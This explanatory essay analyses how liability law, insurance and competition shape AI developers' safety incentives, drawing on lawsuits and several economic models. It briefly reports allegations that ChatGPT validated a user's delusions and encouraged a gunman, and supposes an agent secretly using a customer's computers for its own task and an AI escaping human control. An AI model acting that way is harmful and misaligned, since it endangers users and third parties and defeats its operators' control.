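Two California laws in force since January 2026 make some claims easier. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation. AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that its system did not cause the harm.

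Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa has added a claim about tests of autonomous agents.

A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so these suits can address harm that individual victims can't prove. But they punish a company partly for what it promised. A developer might respond by making its product safer or by saying less about safety, as General Motors preferred to do in the 1950s. The second response would give customers even less information to compare.

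### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some of the suits concern harm to third parties. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, where a judge has allowed the case to proceed. A bank acting for Adams's estate is suing in California, and the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists its claim alongside Raine's.

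In a Florida case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These are the cases for which Polinsky and Shavell consider liability most valuable, but they are also among the hardest to win. The plaintiff has to connect the developer to a crime that somebody else committed, and may have to show that the developer could have foreseen it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence claims of this kind will depend mainly on causation.

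### Why a developer may not pay for the harm

The need to prove cause can defeat a claim even when a product does harm people. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides in some group from 100 to 120. A court normally asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a given death. Here the chance is only 20 in 120, or one in six, so without other evidence every family that sued would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 20 deaths its chatbot caused.

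Chat logs are such evidence because they can show what the chatbot told a particular person. Victims of lead paint or faulty drugs rarely have a comparable record. But the logs don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, which is the point OpenAI is contesting in the Raine case.

Contracts can also limit what victims recover. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at what the user paid in the previous year or $100, whichever is greater. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company cited limited liability in its defence against the Raines. American courts often refuse to apply such caps to deaths and injuries, and the caps do not bind a bystander who never agreed to them. Caps are more effective against a business that has lost money or data.

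A third limit is the size of the firm. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so the accident costs it only $10 million a year on average, and it will spend no more than that to remove the risk. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Raising the damages it owes would make no difference, because it already could not pay them in full.

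Companies can also escape liability when each person loses very little. If a leak costs a million users $20 each, the total is $20 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20. A class action, in which one suit covers everyone affected, can solve this problem, but OpenAI's American consumer terms have ruled out class actions and sent most disputes to private arbitration. SB 243 sets a fixed minimum payment, which makes an individual claim more worthwhile, but the law covers only companion chatbots.

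### When the user also has a reputation to lose

When a professional relies on AI, the law can hold the professional liable instead of the developer. De Chiara and colleagues compare the two rules in a model of a decision-maker who can, with some effort, check an AI's advice before acting on it. Checking catches only some of the AI's hallucinations, which are plausible but unfounded answers. The decision-maker also cares about their reputation, which a bad outcome damages no matter who pays the victim.

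For example, an accountant asks an AI whether various tax schemes are legal, and it approves 1,000 of them. The AI made up its answers about 100 of these schemes, 30 of which are illegal. Each scheme earns the accountant $1,000, and each illegal one costs a client $5,000. Checking costs $10 a scheme and catches 80 of the made-up answers, including 24 about illegal schemes. The accountant cannot tell which of those 80 schemes are illegal, so it is sensible to drop them all.

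Dropping them costs $80,000 in fees and saves clients $120,000. The net gain of $40,000 is well above the $10,000 cost of checking. Whether the accountant checks depends on who pays for mistakes:

| Who compensates the client | Reputational loss per mistake | Accountant's gain from checking, after lost fees and the $10,000 cost | Does the accountant check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $0 | $30,000 | Yes |
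| Developer | $500 | −$78,000 | No |
| Developer | $5,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

Making the accountant liable encourages checking but gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy that buyers cannot observe. Making the developer liable instead encourages that investment, but an accountant with little reputation at stake stops checking. In the last row, the accountant checks to protect a valuable reputation, so holding the developer liable can produce both the investment and the checking.

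De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the user liable is better only when checking is essential and the user would not otherwise do it. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves, because the developer should be liable once the AI is accurate enough that checking adds little. Before then, a better AI can worsen outcomes if it leads users to stop checking when they still should.

Their model also implies that users who can pass liability to the developer may use AI too little, because they foresee that they will not bother to check it and fear for their reputation if it goes wrong. The model assumes that users know how dangerous the activity is and how good the underlying technology is. Users who take accuracy for granted would check less than the model predicts, even if they were liable.

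### What an insurer can do

Liability insurance moves the cost of an accident from the developer to the insurer. On its own, this makes the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer now has a reason to prevent accidents, and it may be better able than a court to demand precautions before anyone is hurt.

A company that sells an AI bookkeeping agent might face expected claims of $1 million a year and pay a premium of $1.2 million. The insurer offers to reduce the premium to $480,000 if a person approves every large payment, because this would cut expected claims to $400,000. Approval costs the company $300,000 a year and saves it $720,000 in premiums, so it adopts the safeguard without any customer having to ask for it.

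This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company keeps its promise. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers make policyholders pay the first part of each loss, set individual premiums, monitor behaviour, require safety standards and refuse claims from companies that broke them. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

Insurers have often failed to do this well. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underpriced policies to win business, accepted box-ticking as proof of safety, and even encouraged policyholders to hide information. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates.

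AI is difficult to insure because past losses are little help in predicting losses from a model that is a few months old. Many customers may also have losses at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 independent customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and must be able to pay it.

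Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that strike outsiders, and less for ordinary product accidents, where market forces already support liability. This is close to Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between strangers and customers. But catastrophes are also the risks that developers have the least reason to insure against voluntarily. The developer with $10 billion in assets expects to lose $10 million a year from its $200 billion risk. Full insurance would cost at least $200 million a year, so the developer doesn't buy it.

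Trout therefore proposes a legal requirement for a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Even partial cover would strengthen their incentive to reduce those risks. If the law required $50 billion of cover and the premium reflected the risk, removing the danger would save a developer about $50 million a year in premiums, on top of the $10 million it already had at stake. The combined incentive would be six times the original, though still well short of $200 million.

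The insurer in this proposal would be a single specialist, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would have no rivals to undercut on price, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement only through an insurer of its own, since the risk would then stay in the same company. A jointly owned insurer would give developers a reason to watch one another, though they might also agree on lax standards for themselves.

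Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The company would probably gain from a larger market for AI insurance, though Trout says it did not fund the research. His proposal requires someone to put a price on accidents that have never happened, an objection he acknowledges.

### AI exclusions and dedicated policies

Ordinary business insurance often used to cover AI without mentioning it, but insurers have begun to change that. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest clause applies to injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to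 exclude AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

The largest developers also have trouble getting enough cover. In October 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 1% of the $50 billion in the example above. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, which would leave the risk with the companies.

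Dedicated policies cover some of what the exclusions remove. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first tests a customer's model, and the policy then covers certain losses if the model's performance falls below the agreed level. A company whose chatbot normally gives 95% correct answers could claim if the figure fell to 85% and the drop caused a loss. The policy rewards reliability, but it would do little about a model that had always been unsafe in a way the first test missed.

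When insurance excludes a loss, a company that can afford the loss becomes more careful because it has to bear it. But a company that the loss would bankrupt anyway may change nothing, and its victims lose the insurance payout they would have received.

An exclusion might at least lead the accounting firm to consider a risk its employees never asked about. If its insurer offers to restore cover for an extra $20,000 a year, or $5,000 with an assistant that has passed certain tests, the firm has a reason to pay up to $15,000 a year more for the tested assistant. The developer then earns more for safety, even though the customer may still take it for granted. But the insurer will offer that discount only if it expects the tests to reduce the claims it pays, and a leak that nobody discovers doesn't lead to a claim.

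## Does competition between AI developers raise or lower safety?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies how to govern AI, argued that when making AI safer reduces its performance, intense competition pushes developers to neglect safety. A critic replied that competition often makes products safer. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers pay for it, and when competition does reduce safety, customers have usually decided that a little more safety isn't worth the price. The critic still expected competition to make AI less safe, but only because AI could harm third parties. The critic wrote that AI safety would not be a big problem if a very powerful AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

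The critic cited Ford's seat belts as an example of customers refusing safety, saying that only 2% of buyers ordered them. Ford reported a much higher figure for 1956, one in seven.

Dafoe's answer depended partly on how he defined safety. If customers insist on safety, competing firms will provide it because they need it to win. He therefore used the word only for safety beyond what performance already requires. By this definition, if an assistant keeps files private because customers would otherwise leave, that counts as performance, while a check that stops fraudsters from using it counts as safety.

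Defining safety this way makes Dafoe's claim true almost automatically, since competition can hardly reward something that doesn't help developers win. A more useful question is how much of the safety that matters goes beyond what customers demand.

Dafoe also argued that competitors can take too much risk even if they alone bear it. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a $100 million contract. Skipping a safety test lets a developer offer its product sooner, which raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, worth $20 million on average, but adds $15 million in expected losses. Each developer therefore gains by skipping the test, whatever the other does. If both skip it, their chances are equal again and each is $15 million worse off on average than if neither had.

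The temptation to cut safety depends on how much a little extra effort improves a developer's chance of winning. It is greatest when the developers are level and disappears if luck decides the contest or one developer is far ahead. Harm to third parties makes the problem worse, as Dafoe accepted, because competitors then also ignore part of the damage.

### What a business customer will pay for

The accounting firm has its own reasons to want a reliable and private assistant. But it has little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control, because a catastrophe would affect the firm whichever developer it bought from.

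Suppose a developer could reduce the yearly chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That would be worth $500 million a year to the world. A customer firm with 400 employees has about one in 20 million of the world's people, so its share of the benefit would be $25 a year. The firm would pay even less than that, because it gets the same protection if other customers pay.

Some customers might pay for safety out of concern for others, just as some people choose companies that give to climate charities. But safety research does more good if the developer publishes it so that rivals can use it. Customers who want to reduce the risk to the world should therefore reward publication too, and published research gives its developer no lasting advantage.

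Some safety measures protect both the customer and the world. An AI agent that secretly uses a customer's computers for a task of its own wastes the customer's money, and the same behaviour may be an early sign of much greater danger. A developer that can show its agents don't do this has a selling point. Competition for business customers may therefore encourage developers to provide some protection against catastrophe, but it gives them much less reason to stop a model from helping a stranger design a weapon.

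### When firms pay for their own accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a market in which competition can lead firms to invest heavily in safety. An upstream provider supplies an AI model to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model saves the agencies money, but it sometimes causes an accident, for instance by giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then pays through a fine or damage to its reputation. The model has four steps:

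1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, which benefits only that agency.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

In the last step, an agency with fewer accidents has a lower cost per booking, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It therefore gains more from its safety training than the industry as a whole does. The agencies anticipate this, so in step 3 they invest more in training than would maximise their combined profit.

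They may even invest more than is best for firms and customers together, which Tsoy calls market welfare. Let m be the number of firms, and let g measure how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The firms exceed the market-welfare level if

g²(m − 1) + g > 2

For five firms with g = 0.8, the left side is 0.64 × 4 + 0.8 = 3.36, so they do. For two firms with g = 0.5, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.75, so they don't. The next table uses Tsoy's formulas to show who gains when one firm reduces its accident costs, with the gains scaled to total $1 across all the firms.

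| | Five firms, g = 0.8 | Two firms, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm itself | $3.67 | $1.33 |
| Loss to its rivals | $2.67 | $0.33 |
| Gain to customers | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| Gain to firms and customers together | $3.10 | $1.75 |

The firm ignores both its rivals' losses and its customers' gains. It invests too much when there are five similar firms, because the rivals' losses are larger, and too little when there are two less similar firms, because the customers' gains are larger. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the five firms collect about 9% more data than market welfare requires, and the two firms about 13% less.

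Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each product safer. If g stays at 0.8 and the number of firms rises from two to five, each firm invests about 20% less under the same assumption, because it sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. Having more downstream firms does encourage the provider to invest, since one round of training then helps more customers. With enough downstream firms, the provider may invest so much that they invest nothing themselves.

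The provider may still invest too little, because it has to share the benefit. Suppose that safety training costs it $3 million and would save five agencies $1 million each on their own training. If the provider and each agency split the savings equally when they bargain, the provider can raise its fees by only $2.5 million in total. It therefore doesn't do the training, although the industry would be $2 million better off if it did. The agencies would together be willing to pay more, but each negotiates only for itself, after the provider has already spent the money.

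In this example customers are no less safe, because the agencies do the training themselves, though at a higher total cost. The provider's reluctance to train reduces safety only if its training would have gone beyond what the agencies do.

Competition between providers matters less in this model than competition between their customers. In an extension with several providers, where switching is costly, the agencies pay lower fees but safety investment stays the same. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give agencies another option. If agencies actually use one, total safety investment is generally lower, because no provider is training for all of them.

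These results assume that downstream firms pay for accidents, but the agency doesn't pay if nobody traces the bad advice to it. Market welfare also leaves out any harm to customers that firms don't pay for. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the result for the five firms. If safety training could prevent nearly all the unpaid harm, the appendix's formula implies that the firms invest too little when training prevents more than about 22 cents of unpaid harm for every dollar it saves the firm in accident costs. The same calculation would apply to harm to strangers.

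Tsoy also considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model therefore supports Dafoe's critic on safety failures that hurt the firms responsible, but offers little evidence about the kind that worried Dafoe.

### Racing to release a product

A developer can also make a product safer by testing it for longer. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how a rival affects the decision to wait. In their model, two developers each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe. An unsafe product does harm in the period it is released, and its developer then withdraws it.

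In Choi and colleagues' model, the first developer to release a safe product keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. They explain that early users provide data for improving an AI system, and that switching becomes harder once an assistant has learned someone's habits. The model also allows the developers' risks to be correlated. Many AI systems use similar methods, so if one is unsafe, another is more likely to be unsafe too.

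Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product earns $100 million per period if its developer has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the developer $120 million in liability. Releasing immediately then loses $10 million on average. A period of testing would show for certain whether the product was safe, so the two developers would earn most in total if both waited.

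But if the first developer to release keeps 80% of the market instead of half, being first is worth $30 million whenever both products turn out to be safe. The chance that both are safe is 25% if the risks are unrelated and 40% if they are fairly similar (a correlation of 0.6). Each developer weighs this advantage against the expected loss from releasing early, which is $10 million if it releases alone and $5 million if the two share the market.

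| Risks and first mover's share | Value of being first | Gain from early release if the rival waits | Gain if the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar risks, 80% | $12 million | $2 million | $7 million | Both release early |
| Unrelated risks, 80% | $7.5 million | −$2.5 million | $2.5 million | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Unrelated risks, 60% | $2.5 million | −$7.5 million | −$2.5 million | Both wait |

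In the first row, each developer releases early whatever its rival does, although both would be $5 million better off if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the second row, they would wait if they trusted each other to wait, but both may still release early for fear of missing out.

Similar technology makes the race worse because it gives rival products similar risks. A developer with a safe product has to share the market only if its rival's product is also safe. When the risks are similar, the rival's product probably is safe, so the developer has more to gain from arriving first.

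### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also delay a release. Suppose now that the two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe product costs its developer $100 million, testing detects only three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first to release keeps 60% of the market.

A developer that releases first can expect to earn $4 million. Its rival can expect $16 million by waiting, because it enters only after seeing that the product is safe. If both wait, each has to rely on its own imperfect test and can expect about $7 million. So neither wants to go first, even though together they would earn $20 million if one did and only about $14 million if both waited.

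Choi and colleagues call the developers' reluctance to go first "insufficient entry," but entry here is too low only for maximizing the developers' combined profit. An early release has a 60% chance of causing harm. If both developers test first, the chance that an unsafe product reaches the public falls to about 26%. When an accident would do enough damage to outsiders, society benefits from this reluctance.

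A developer benefits from letting a rival take the risk first only if the rival's accident would leave it unharmed. Neither would benefit from waiting if a failure would destroy both companies and much else. The model also assumes that developers discover harm quickly and can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives obviously dangerous advice, but not for one that leaks files unnoticed or for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

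### When partial liability is enough

A developer without rivals can also choose the wrong time to release, because it ignores any harm it doesn't pay for. But it also ignores benefits to customers that it can't charge for. Choi and colleagues show that these two mistakes cancel out if

D/L = 1 + C

Here D is the total harm from an unsafe product, L is the part the developer pays, and C is the consumer surplus from a safe product, meaning the benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Profit from a safe product is set at 1, so C is measured in multiples of profit.

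If a firm pays $1 of every $10 of harm, D/L is 10. Consumer surplus must then be nine times profit for the firm to make the same decision as someone who counted all the harm and all the benefit, because the firm counts a tenth of each. If consumer surplus only equals profit, the firm has to pay half the harm to make that decision.

Suppose profit and consumer surplus are each $100 million, and an unsafe product does $1 billion of harm, of which the firm pays $100 million. A firm that had to decide once, without testing, would release the product whenever the chance that it was unsafe was below 50%, but society should accept a chance of at most about 17%.

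Liability at the right level corrects the release decision of a single developer, or of two that act together. It doesn't remove the reward for being first, so rivals may still release too early. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing that reward, for example by supporting open-weight models that give customers an alternative to the market leader. In Tsoy's model, relying on open-weight models tends to reduce investment in safety, so this policy could slow the race but leave each product less thoroughly trained. Choi and colleagues think rules against premature release may be justified where governments can do little about the first mover's advantage.

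### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI ends in a catastrophe affecting everyone.

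When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though a firm that succeeds can expect to be worse off for it.

A firm may have reason to compete even for a prize worth less than nothing. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the research from the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

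Suppose that building AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each firm $200 billion, and that otherwise the firm that builds it first gains $100 billion. Building it first is worth 0.4 × $100 billion − 0.6 × $200 billion, or −$80 billion, on average. But if a rival builds it first, the firm loses $120 billion on average, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the gain. All the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it is $40 billion better off, on average, building it first.

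Giving firms more computing power or money always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are only a few, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, but above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A policy that restricts computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few developers.

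Economists disagree about whether every extra competitor reduces safety. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises once there are two competitors, but that adding more makes the players less reckless. Each player in that model chooses how much dangerous activity to undertake, whereas firms in the later model divide resources between speed and safety. The effect of adding a developer thus depends on how developers compete, and none of these models can settle that by itself.

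### Why the models give different answers

| Model | What firms choose | Who suffers from a failure | Main effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | How much to spend on safety training | The downstream firm pays for accidents | Rival firms invest more than maximises industry profit |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release a product | The developer pays part of the harm | Either a premature release or a delay |
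| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Everyone, including rivals | More firms mean more speed and more risk |

In Tsoy's model, safety helps a firm win because fewer accidents mean lower costs and more sales. Dafoe would count most of this safety as performance. In the other two models, safety makes it harder to win, because testing takes time and safety research uses resources that could have gone into speed. The harm also spreads further from the firm that caused it as we move down the table.

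One developer can face all three situations. It may compete to make its assistant more accurate for accountants, release the assistant too early to keep up with a rival, and spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. Competition can therefore improve the safety that customers notice while weakening protection for everyone else. If an assistant invents fewer tax rules each year, that doesn't show that the risk of a catastrophe has fallen.

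The critic's explanation is also most convincing here. A race can happen without third-party harm, as the $100 million contract shows. But if developers had to bear all the harm they might cause, they would have much more reason to agree to slow down, and customers who shared the risk would have more reason to pay them to do so.

### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, gave up some performance to make its model less useful to attackers. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

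Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. This hurts some customers, because security teams use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. Most of the people it protects may never have used Kimi. This is safety in Dafoe's sense, and a company that cared only about immediate sales would have had little reason to provide it.

The model still did well elsewhere despite the sacrifice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the model led other open-weight models on a general index of AI progress from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. However, the index doesn't show whether Moonshot lost customers. The company may have acted to avoid trouble with regulators, to protect its reputation or because its staff thought it was right. The three models leave out that last motive, because the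 firms in them care only about their own gains and losses.

Moonshot reduced the harm from its own progress but kept competing on capability. If the test is a good guide, potential victims are still worse off than before the release. An attacker who moves from the old Kimi to the new one gets a much more capable tool, even without the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot also made the model's weights public in November, so an attacker can try to train the missing skills back into it.

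### Agreeing on a limit

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, but several could agree to slow down together. So far, developers have mostly set their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and notes that most such measures are voluntary.

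A joint accord in September 2026 did little to change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Better controls inside each company may prevent accidents, but they don't remove the advantage of being first.

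On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Whether such an agreement would hold depends on what a developer could gain by breaking it. In the example with unrelated risks and an 80% market share for the first mover, a developer that trusts its rival to wait loses $2.5 million by releasing early, so a believable promise to wait is enough. With similar risks, it gains $2 million by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than $2 million and a reliable way to detect cheating.

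*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar choice over a longer period. In the model, two firms can pause or race at any time, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Going beyond that level risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, equally capable firms pause if they are slightly beyond the safe level but race if they are far beyond it. An agreement to pause may therefore be easier to keep if the firms make it early.

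*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities. A lab that suspects a rival of having a stronger unreleased AI system has a reason to keep racing, even if the suspicion is wrong.

The labs would therefore need a measure of capability that they all trusted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A shared limit could bar labs from going below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

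Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text. Labs could then keep racing without reaching the limit, much as carmakers once strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test measured.

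Companies may want common limits for commercial as well as public-spirited reasons. UChicago Harris quotes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. His model also suggests that one firm could get its rivals to slow down by committing to a slower, safer pace, but only if they believed the commitment.

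An agreed limit on capability would restrict the leading labs first and give the others time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore lose the most at first, and each would want assurance that developers outside the agreement, such as Moonshot, could not overtake it.
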